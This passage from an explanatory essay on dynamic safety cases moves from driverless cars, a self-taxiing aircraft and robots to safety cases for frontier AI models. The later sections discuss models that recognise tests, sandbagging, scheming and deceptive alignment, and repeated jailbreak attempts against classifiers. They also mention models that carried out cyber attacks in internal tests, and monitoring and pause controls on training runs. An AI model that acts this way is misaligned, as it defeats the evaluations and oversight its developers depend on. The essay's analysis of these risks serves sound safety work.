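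A top-level claim about unreasonable risk is too general to reveal this kind of failure by itself. The case also needs specific lower-level claims, such as "The car remains stopped until the school bus retracts its stop arm." Engineers can test that claim before every software release and check it against recordings from the road. The claim would have come into doubt on 22 September 2025, more than five weeks before Waymo decided to correct the software.

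## Can the safety case itself be evaluated or updated during operation?

In a dynamic assurance case, people or software use data from operation to re-evaluate the claims or their confidence levels. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed such safety cases in 2015, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. If a program had compared the recordings from Waymo's cars with the company's safety case every day, for example, it might have marked a claim about school buses as doubtful after the first violation.

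Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* lists four steps in the life cycle: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. For the school buses, engineers would identify what could make the claim uncertain, such as a software update. They would monitor how often cars passed an extended stop arm, analyse whether the count weakened the claim, and respond by changing the software, the argument or both. Habli wants engineers to watch for early signs of danger as well as faults. He also expects the argument to be incomplete at any given time, with its gaps recorded as open tasks. His slides do not settle how much of this work software should do.

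### An aircraft that taxis by itself

Denney and Pai later applied the idea at NASA's Ames Research Center to an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes how it works. A camera on the wing films the runway, and a neural network estimates from the images how far the aircraft is from the painted centreline and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller then steers. The aircraft must not run off the side of the runway, but it must not keep stopping either.

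While the aircraft moved, software forecast its true distance from the centreline, with a range of uncertainty, and estimated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far. The software also checked for camera images unlike those used to train the network. A display showed the estimates and the action the aircraft should take. The engineers had trained the network in clear and overcast weather. They then tried it at an intersection with no centreline, and on a stretch with shadows and an obscured line, where the aircraft veered away.

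Denney and colleagues call these mid-mission updates the inner loop. In the outer loop, between missions, engineers use the accumulated records to reassess the risk of the whole design. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai use the outer loop to catch practical drift, where an organisation gradually relaxes its precautions and nobody notices the growing risk because there are no accidents.

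In their example, one precaution is to disconnect the neural network when its position estimates go wrong. This worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. To get aircraft off the runway sooner, the operator then lets the network stay connected for longer. By the original standard, the disconnection now fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi runs. Denney and Pai use Bayes' rule to combine the tests with the runs, which gives a new success rate of

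(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 0.71

They also raise their estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings, from 5% to 6.7%. The calculated chance of running off the side rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about 1.5 times the approved level. The increase is too small to move the aircraft into a higher risk category, so a manager who looked only at the category would miss it. When the operator also delays the emergency brakes, the chance rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and exceeds the permitted risk, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

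The figures are illustrative, but they show how much risk can grow before an accident happens. The calculation hides part of the deterioration because it combines 32 tests from before the operator relaxed the system with 10 runs from afterwards, when the disconnection worked only 60% of the time. Denney and Pai had also set a simple limit of 2 failures in 10 runs, which the 4 failures exceeded.

### Measuring whether assumptions hold

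People use the term "dynamic safety case" for at least three activities. Software can check whether an assumption in the safety case still holds, which changes neither the argument nor the machine. It can recalculate the confidence in a claim, which changes a number attached to the argument. It can also choose an operating mode from a set that engineers have already justified, which changes what the machine does.

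The limit of 2 failures in 10 runs is a safety performance indicator, a quantity measured in operation and compared with a threshold to show whether a claim still holds. Aviation had long used such indicators before UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, introduced them for driverless vehicles. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that the standard ties each indicator to a particular claim, and that crossing the threshold means the claim is false.

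Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting how often the software classified an object with low confidence. For the school buses, the number of times a vehicle passed an extended stop arm would have been a leading indicator, because it rises before any child is hurt.

An indicator can also test a component failure rate taken from a handbook, which engineers often use when they have no data of their own. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, propose checking these rates on driverless factory vehicles. They use a fault tree to find the components that matter most, and calculate how far each one's failure rate could rise above the handbook figure before the vehicle misses its safety target. They record that limit in a "safety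 contract", along with the part of the argument that relies on it. If the observed rate exceeds the limit, engineers know which part to revisit.

The vehicle's control system, for instance, could fail about eight and a half times as often as the handbook assumes before reaching its limit, but that limit is only 3.4 failures per trillion hours, if the rates are hourly. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles running continuously would average one failure in about 3,300 years. The method is therefore much more useful for parts that fail often enough for their failures to be counted, although even one early failure of the control system would be a strong warning.

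Indicators like these give a yes or no answer. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, notes that run-time monitors usually report only whether a limit has been broken, not how confident anyone should be about the probability of failure. It may also be uncertain whether the conditions in a claim hold. For example, a claim about driving in rain is hard to check if the car cannot determine whether drizzle counts as rain.

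### Updating confidence with subjective logic

Herd and Heinemann try to provide that missing measure of confidence with subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. Belief is the weight of evidence that the claim is true, disbelief is the weight of evidence that it is false, and uncertainty is the weight that the evidence has not yet committed either way. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

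belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Before any observations, uncertainty is 1. After one success, belief is 1/3 and uncertainty is 2/3. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability one would assume with no evidence, usually 0.5.

Their example is software that helps a car through motorway construction zones, using a neural network to detect traffic cones. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008 in the claim that it performs well. Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty by hand, because the team may not know how good its test images were.

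In operation, a monitor looks at ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Three violations in ten frames give the indicator a belief of 7/12, a disbelief of 3/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. The software then updates the claim with the rule

new opinion = ¬I ⊠ (C ⊕ I)

where C is the old opinion about the claim and I is the opinion from the ten frames. The symbol ⊕ stands for fusion, which adds the new observations to the old ones. ¬I swaps belief and disbelief in the indicator. The symbol ⊠ stands for a challenge, which moves part of the claim's belief into disbelief and leaves uncertainty alone. The more violations there are, the more belief it moves.

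The challenge makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that it moves a share of belief equal to the disbelief from the ten frames. Starting from the test results, without the extra uncertainty, the belief would be:

| Violations in ten frames | Adding the observations only | With the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 71.6% |

In a standard Bayesian update, as in the middle column, three bad frames out of ten barely change the result because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from this approach. They argue that somebody should act promptly on a violation, whereas the absence of violations is only weak evidence that builds up slowly.

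They tested the method in a driving simulator. In one scene the network missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim fell as the violations appeared and then recovered slowly. By the end of the drive, both uncertainty and belief were lower than at the start. In a drive without violations, belief grew. A short night-time drive produced too little evidence to remove much of the uncertainty.

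These results show that the rule behaves as its designers intended, but the researchers did not test whether a fall in belief predicts danger. The simulator also gave the monitor the position of every cone, which a car on a real road would not have.

The definition of a violation is also a problem. A frame in which the network misses four cones out of ten counts as a success, and so does a frame with no cones. An hour on a motorway without cones would therefore increase confidence that the network can detect them. The method also treats each group of ten frames as independent, although consecutive groups may show the same cones in nearly the same positions. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax that assumption.

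Responding quickly makes the belief figure less accurate. In the example with three violations, the challenge lowers belief as much as about 820 additional bad frames would if the software added them to the old observations. Belief would then need roughly 11,500 frames without a violation to climb back to 95%. The 71.6% therefore works better as an alarm level that prompts a safety manager to investigate or to keep cars out of construction zones for now. It does not estimate how often the network detects cones, so an engineer who put it into a calculation like the nurse's would get the wrong answer. A company could reasonably use the Bayesian number to estimate risk and the penalised one to decide when to investigate. Both depend on how somebody chose to combine the evidence, as does any single figure for confidence in an argument.

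Denney and colleagues show confidence more simply, by colouring the goals in a GSN diagram green, orange or red as data arrive. Under their strict rule, a goal turns red if any goal beneath it does. A permissive alternative turns it red only if no goal beneath it is still green. The strict rule suits most safety arguments better, because a goal normally depends on all the goals beneath it.

### Certificates with conditions

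Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp introduced conditional safety certificates in 2013 for machines that connect to one another in combinations nobody has tested. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) traces the idea to the computer scientist John Rushby, who had proposed doing part of certification while a system runs.

Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities*, explain the certificates with a tractor that pulls a round baler, a machine that rolls cut hay into bales. The baler steers the tractor along the row of hay, sets its speed, stops it when the bale is large enough and ejects the bale. Farmers buy tractors, balers and sensors from different companies. With 20 tractors, 30 balers and 10 sensors, there would be 6,000 combinations to analyse. If each product has its own certificate, only 60 certificates are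 needed.

A certificate lists the guarantees that a machine can give and the conditions for each. One hazard is that the tractor moves off by itself while somebody is standing near it. The baler's certificate has three levels:

- Full automation, if the tractor offers a strong enough guarantee against moving off by itself.
- Full automation in certain areas only, if the tractor's guarantee is weaker. Satellite positioning and a map show whether the field is far from houses.
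- Very limited operation otherwise, with no automatic steering and no automatic start from standstill.

When the farmer connects the machines, they exchange certificates and calculate which conditions hold, using only true or false values. The baler then offers the best level whose conditions are all true. Safety experts or an authorised body must check the argument behind every level before issuing the certificate, so the machines do not have to evaluate whether an argument is sound.

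This is the most practical of the three activities because people have done the difficult thinking in advance. However, much of the risk then lies in the conditions. If the map leaves out a new playground, the baler will choose the wrong level even though its certificate is valid. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the positioning must be safe too, but assume that it is in their example. They also say the certificates lack maturity.

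### Completing the argument while the system runs

ENTRUST, a method for software that reconfigures itself, goes further by having software generate part of the argument. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle that measures the sea with three sensors. For every 10 metres, the vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules. If it cannot find a suitable configuration within two seconds of a change, it must stop.

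At design time, the engineers prove that the controller cannot get stuck and that it will always stop when it should. They write an argument with blanks for whatever depends on the state of the sensors. During the mission, the software calculates which configurations would meet the requirements, picks the one with the lowest cost, and fills in the blanks with the results.

In one test, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements per second to one. At the same speed and with the same sensors, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements every 10 metres. The software compared 147 combinations of speed and sensors in less than 1.5 seconds. It replaced sensor 3 with sensor 1, increased the speed to 3.2 metres per second and produced a completed argument for the new configuration.

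The method also worked on a prototype currency-trading system, which chose among 64 combinations of online services and skipped a trade if it found no suitable combination in time. Calinescu and colleagues showed that software can complete an argument in seconds and that the same method works for very different systems. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of sensors or services, which limits the method to hundreds of configurations.

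In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (2022), Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues consider even this too slow for groups of robots that reconfigure rapidly. They propose writing a module of the argument in advance for each service, such as distance sensing, and having software join the modules to match the new configuration. They illustrate this with two robots in a factory.

ENTRUST also does the most important safety work at design time. The engineers proved before launch that the vehicle would stop, the only requirement they label as safety. The software fills in only the parts of the argument about measurements, energy and cost. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are right and that the rest of the vehicle works correctly, so the completed argument covers only the choice of configuration.

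In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues propose a framework that covers design, operation and later modifications. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down at one radiation level and halts at a higher one. The team used model checking, which examines every state that a model of the system can reach, to verify that the robot's safety controller switches modes correctly.

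Whenever an engineer saves a change to one set of requirements, a program repeats the relevant checks and rebuilds that part of the argument. In the planned run-time phase, software would reopen a goal if a monitored assumption failed or confidence fell too low. The team has built only the design-time phase. It has shown that engineers can keep an argument consistent with their models, but the argument does not yet change while a robot is on patrol.

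### "Invalid to begin"

In their slides, Denney and colleagues describe an objection from the traditional view of safety cases, which holds that an argument was invalid to begin with if it needs updating after operation starts. They respond that operation should confirm that the system stays within its approved level of risk. Engineers also have to define what they will update, when and how often.

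The objection holds for safety cases that were flawed from the start, but not for those that were sound when written. The Nimrod's safety case relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist, and no data from later flights could have made that argument valid. But if a pump's safety case assumes batteries less than two years old and the hospital stops replacing them, the argument was valid when written and no longer covers the pump. An estimate based on 32 flight tests should also change after 10,000 real runs, even if the engineers analysed the tests perfectly.

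Frequent updates also risk loosening the safety case until it permits whatever the system does. Under the slides' update rule, suppose that a fault occurred in 10 of 1,000 trial runs, so the engineers allow 5 in the next 500. If 8 occur, the component has exceeded its allowance, but the updated rate is 18 in 1,500, or 1.2%, so the allowance for the following 500 runs rises to 6.

To guard against this, Denney and colleagues keep the limit on accident risk fixed as new data arrive. They advise stopping operation if the updated overall risk exceeds that limit. A safety case that updates itself needs at least one such limit, and the people under pressure to keep the system running should not be able to change it alone.

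### Who approves an automatic change?

Experts approve every level of a conditional safety certificate before the machines connect. ENTRUST stores each version of the argument so that auditors can examine it later, and people can endorse major changes before they take effect. Denney and Pai expect that software could make some changes to a safety case and that people would make the others.

None of these projects reports that a regulator has accepted an automatic change to a safety case. Calinescu and colleagues wrote that they would need evidence from real use before approaching a regulator. They cite British aviation rules that let small drones adapt functions such as collision avoidance within sight of a human operator, but allowing a drone to change its behaviour under supervision does not mean allowing software to rewrite its safety argument.

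Regulators have shown some interest. According to NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), the US aviation and nuclear regulators were briefed on AdvoCATE, the program Denney and Pai use to build their safety cases. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators, in their joint principles on AI, emphasise assurance documents that evolve over a system's life. However, regulators have long wanted up-to-date safety cases, and people can do the updating. Herd and Heinemann suggest that regulators may prefer periodic summaries and a record of decisions to a live stream of confidence levels.

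Regulators also have little track record to judge. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, found that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce. A regulator would probably find it easiest to accept a fixed list of permitted changes, each with its own conditions and evidence. It would then be approving a procedure, as Utah's doctors do when they approve prescription renewals through a protocol.

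### From prepared responses to single events

A conditional certificate could settle some decisions for the infusion pump. It might allow the full dose of opioid while a working monitor tracks the patient's breathing, and a lower dose if the monitor is disconnected. The pump could then change modes by itself. But the nurse could not use the certificate to determine whether a particular flow alarm was false unless its conditions included a reliable test for that.

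The taxiing software comes closer to assessing a single event, because it estimates the risk to one aircraft from its current camera images, but engineers still have to decide in advance how much risk is too much and how the aircraft should respond. ENTRUST can select a combination of speed and sensors that nobody has examined individually, but people chose the range of speeds, the requirements and the cost formula, and specified stopping as the fallback when nothing else works.

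*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) argues that some claims about autonomous systems can take a definite form only at run time, and that a system should use assurance cases to judge its own safety and that of other systems. Somebody would still have to define beforehand the claims such a system could make and the evidence that would support them.

All of these methods therefore choose among responses, or kinds of response, that people analysed beforehand. They can choose faster than a person and with more recent data, but they can still choose wrongly if the data about the event are inaccurate, as happened with Cruise's car.

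## Can safety cases be made for general-purpose AI models?

Engineers can analyse a baler's responses in advance because a baler does only one job. A general-purpose AI model, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT, might write a poem, repair software or plan a chemistry experiment, depending on what somebody asks for. Researchers and AI companies have nevertheless been trying since about 2024 to write safety cases for the most capable of these models, which they call frontier AI.

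Much of the early work came from GovAI, a research centre, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. GovAI's researchers cited the use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and driverless vehicles as precedent. AISI started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. That November, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) set out a template for arguing that the risk from a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks is acceptable. The researchers wanted to bring separate safety techniques into one framework.

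The second reason is stronger, because an AI company may have test results, safeguards and monitoring without having written down why together they justify releasing a model. The precedent from older industries is weaker support, since researchers have little evidence that safety cases made those industries safer.

### What general-purpose models change

A safety case covers a system used for "a given application in a given environment", and a general-purpose model has no single application or environment. According to Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating its operating conditions, and they usually consider only its intended use. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. A developer could limit the claim to one use, such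 as summarising a company's documents, but people will use the same model for thousands of other things. Many authors therefore specify the harm instead of the use, and claim that the model will not cause a catastrophe.

The system is also less clearly defined than it was for the infusion pump. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Engineers cannot log a hazard that comes from a capability nobody knows the model has. The model's behaviour also changes with its instructions, further training and the software tools it can use. If a hospital builds a product on another company's model, that company may update the model without notice, and the hospital's test results then describe a model that is no longer running.

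Some users will deliberately try to cause harm, which changes what the "environment" is. The pump's engineers had to allow for tired nurses, but not for thousands of people searching for a way to make the pump dangerous. Suppose that a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts to get instructions for a weapon. If one person tries 1,000 different wordings, and each has an independent chance of working, the probability that at least one gets through is

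1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

A failure rate measured on ordinary requests says little about this person, who will also share any wording that works.

The "body of evidence" is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks. If it can't recognise tests, it has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 realistic ones without a failure. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, that chance rises to 74%. Testers could compensate by running ten times as many tests, but only if they knew how often the model recognised them, and no number of tests would be enough if it recognised them all.

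### An inability argument, from claim to defeater

Researchers have proposed three main kinds of argument for these models. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards prevent anyone from using its dangerous abilities, or that the model can be trusted to behave well. Inability is the simplest to argue, because a model that cannot plan a cyber attack poses no danger of that kind, whatever its users want.

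Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an inability argument about scheming, the secret pursuit of unintended goals. With the results from the company's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the argument looks roughly like this:

- Claim: When used inside Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.
  - Claim 1: To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and what is happening around it.
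    - Evidence: earlier publications, threat modelling and examples
  - Claim 2: The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - Claim 2.1: It lacks the stealth.
      - Evidence: It solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges.
    - Claim 2.2: It lacks the situational awareness.
      - Evidence: It solved 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

Claim 2 holds if either of the two claims beneath it is true, but both depend on the model having done its best. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, would therefore defeat both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six outside reviewers found no proof that Gemini had not sandbagged.

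There are also very few tests. If the five stealth challenges were a random sample of tasks that need stealth, a score of 2 out of 5 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for the true success rate. For 2 out of 11, the interval would be about 2% to 52%. The challenges were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have in use, either of which could make it more capable.

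Claim 1 depends on a comparison with human employees, and the reviewers had already found a counterexample in the CrowdStrike outage. They added that AI systems act faster than employees, can make the same mistake in every copy at once, and may produce more work than people can check. Human overseers are also prone to alert fatigue and complacency.

Even if every claim in DeepMind's safety case were true when written, the argument would soon go out of date. The case says the model lacks certain abilities, including situational awareness, which DeepMind is working to improve because it makes models more useful. To allow for this, DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so that a model under them is unlikely to become dangerous before the next regular tests. The reviewers wanted the case to state what behaviour would make it invalid. That would be more useful than a testing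 schedule alone, because an engineer who saw the behaviour would know to reopen the case immediately.

### When the model has the ability

Inability arguments already fail for some risks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Nobody could truthfully complete Buhl and colleagues' template for Astra, so the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards and the model's behavior.

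Clymer and colleagues sketched a safeguards argument in 2025 that combines three kinds of evidence, according to Lee and colleagues. The developer describes who might misuse the model and how, has testers try to get past the safeguards, and plans how to respond if somebody succeeds. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers for dangerous content. The classifier is a runtime monitor, like the pump's flow check, and makes a decision about each exchange that the safety case cannot make in advance.

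A safeguards argument also needs evidence that the safeguards are switched on. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran without the company's bioweapon classifiers over 11 months. The company disclosed this itself and downgraded the verdict it had given in February. Even excellent test results for the classifiers would not have been evidence that those exchanges were safe. The Nimrod's safety case similarly described fire suppression in a bay that had none.

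Trust is the hardest of the three to argue for, because the evidence has to show what a model will choose to do in untested situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed public attempts, with eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) is low, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm if this were wrong, and that it has considered enough of the ways harm could happen.

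For the claim about unnoticed misalignment, Anthropic uses four lines of evidence:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes that it designed to be adversarial
- an analysis of how it trained the current models
- tests of their behaviour

This is better than relying on tests alone, but the four are not independent. If earlier models had hidden their goals successfully, Anthropic's experience with them would be misleading in the same way as the new tests. The company lists as one limitation of the argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

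### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three researchers at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examines the sketches and templates that AI companies, AISI, GovAI and others have produced since 2024. AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in older industries, and Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless AI researchers also adopt those industries' methods.

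Feakins and colleagues mainly object that the sketches start too late. In most of them, a developer finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found no problem serious enough to prevent release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers' safety cases to include earlier decisions too, such as which data they removed before training. They also disagree with AISI researchers' suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter mainly for less capable systems. They think the developer's culture matters more when a model is dangerous and poorly understood.

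Some of their objections concern the arguments themselves. In Buhl and colleagues' template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument between them. As with the pump's battery tests, the warrant is left unstated. The critics also question the common practice of counting only catastrophes, which an influential 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The older industries would treat a model's having learned the wrong goal as a hazard even if the expected damage were below a billion dollars, and the severity would affect how much the developer had to do about it.

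Feakins and colleagues illustrate the kind of safety case they want with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it addresses two hazardous events. In the first, a model's capabilities help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

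They work through the weapons hazard in more detail. The model learned about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer therefore trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse to help with weapons. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also trains it to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Training on ratings can also teach a model to flatter its users, and somebody with authority has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

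The example records things that a test report would leave out, including decisions and a harm that one of the safeguards causes. But the evidence in the diagram comes from published research on various systems, so it shows the form of an argument, not that any particular model is safe. The example also gives no estimate of how many dangerous requests would still get through.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on how much risk to accept. They note that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the severity would seem infinite, and they suggest using the ALARP test to deal with this. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so somebody still has to decide what probability of such a disaster is tolerable.

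Their comparison with engines also has limits, because engineers can calculate much of what an engine will do from its design, whereas AI developers have to test a model to find out what it can do. A safety case for a model will therefore depend more on tests after training than one for an engine does, even if developers document every earlier decision. The complaint about timing is still right, because a model can cause harm before anybody decides to release it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) now says that risks are emerging earlier, during development.

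### What 112 studies left out

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on how people construct safety cases for AI. They searched four digital libraries, followed up references, and included work available up to August 2025. No more than 10% of the studies linked the claims in a safety case both to monitoring in operation and to what the organisation would do about the results.

Without that link, a company could watch its model closely and still not know which claim a worrying result undermined. It might also keep relying on a claim that an update had made false. Lee and colleagues' own template therefore requires authors to state which changes, such as a new model version or access to a new tool, would force them to recheck the argument.

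They also found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than some alternative without showing that the alternative was safe, or how much worse would be too much. Many relied on test results without saying how independent, recent or repeatable the tests were. The 10% figure is a rough guide to current practice, since several of the 112 studies are older works that do not concern AI, and companies may monitor their models in ways they have not published. Still, it suggests that researchers have spent far more effort on arguing for approval than on what happens after approval.

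### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI has since proposed safety cases for training, a stage that most of the sketches leave out. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

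*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documents have to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, keeps it contained, and monitors the run. Another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

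Some of the provisions belong to the argument, and others are rules for what happens during a run:

| Provision | Design time or run time | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Written case, dissent report and response | Design time | What the reviewers know about the run's risks |
| Review with individual vetoes | Design time | Whether the run may start or continue |
| Automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a deadline | Run time | What happens when staff do not respond |
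| Plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem may invalidate the case | Run time | What happens when the argument no longer holds |

The plan to pause affected runs supplies the connection that Lee and colleagues found missing from most studies. If someone finds a security flaw in the model's containment software, for example, the containment claim is in doubt, and the company should pause every run that relies on that claim without waiting for the flaw to cause harm.

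The automatic pause protects against inattention, but it does not stop the run if an engineer acknowledges a real alert in time and wrongly dismisses it. Procedures that OpenAI announced in August were stricter about dismissing alerts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring tools had to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff had to pause the run unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Pausing is much easier to justify as a fallback for a training run than for an aircraft or a driverless car, because a run can usually stop without hurting anyone and the loss is mostly time and money.

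An hour is still a long time if a model is attacking another company's computers. On 18 November, OpenAI described faster controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. For other problems, a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but deciding to give the order takes longer.

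The dissent report is worth little if its author fears for their job. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, an outside reviewer would have good reason to ask how often dissent has changed or stopped a run.

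### What the other companies promise and publish

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the third revision since late April. The policy sets rules for the company's risk reports, such as the period each covers and what it may redact. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but the policy's thresholds also help determine whether a model is safe enough. The August report lists changes to two of them, for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. An outside reader therefore has to check whether a model's rating changed because of the model or because of the threshold.

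The reports can at least include unfavourable findings. In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It did so partly because three of its models had carried out cyber attacks during internal tests.

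Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to regular tests for dangerous capabilities. The September 2025 version covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. Outside reviewers noted that it addresses the three separately, so it could miss a case in which a malicious user and a scheming model made each other more dangerous.

That case and Anthropic's risk reports are the closest things to full safety cases that the large developers have published. DeepMind's covers only one kind of risk, while Anthropic's 186-page August report covers several. The August report allows for redactions, so outsiders may not see all the evidence. Outside reviewers have examined both companies' arguments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage in 2025 and March 2026. The August report also includes a review by Claude,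 which has the same weakness as any check by a model with similar training. Claude is also the subject of the argument, which further weakens its review.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure workspace on its premises. DeepMind's reviewers had to guess how the company used its model, and this closer form of review could solve that problem. But under OpenAI's guidelines, its own senior staff hold the vetoes. AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, but hopes that shared good practice will later inform formal standards.
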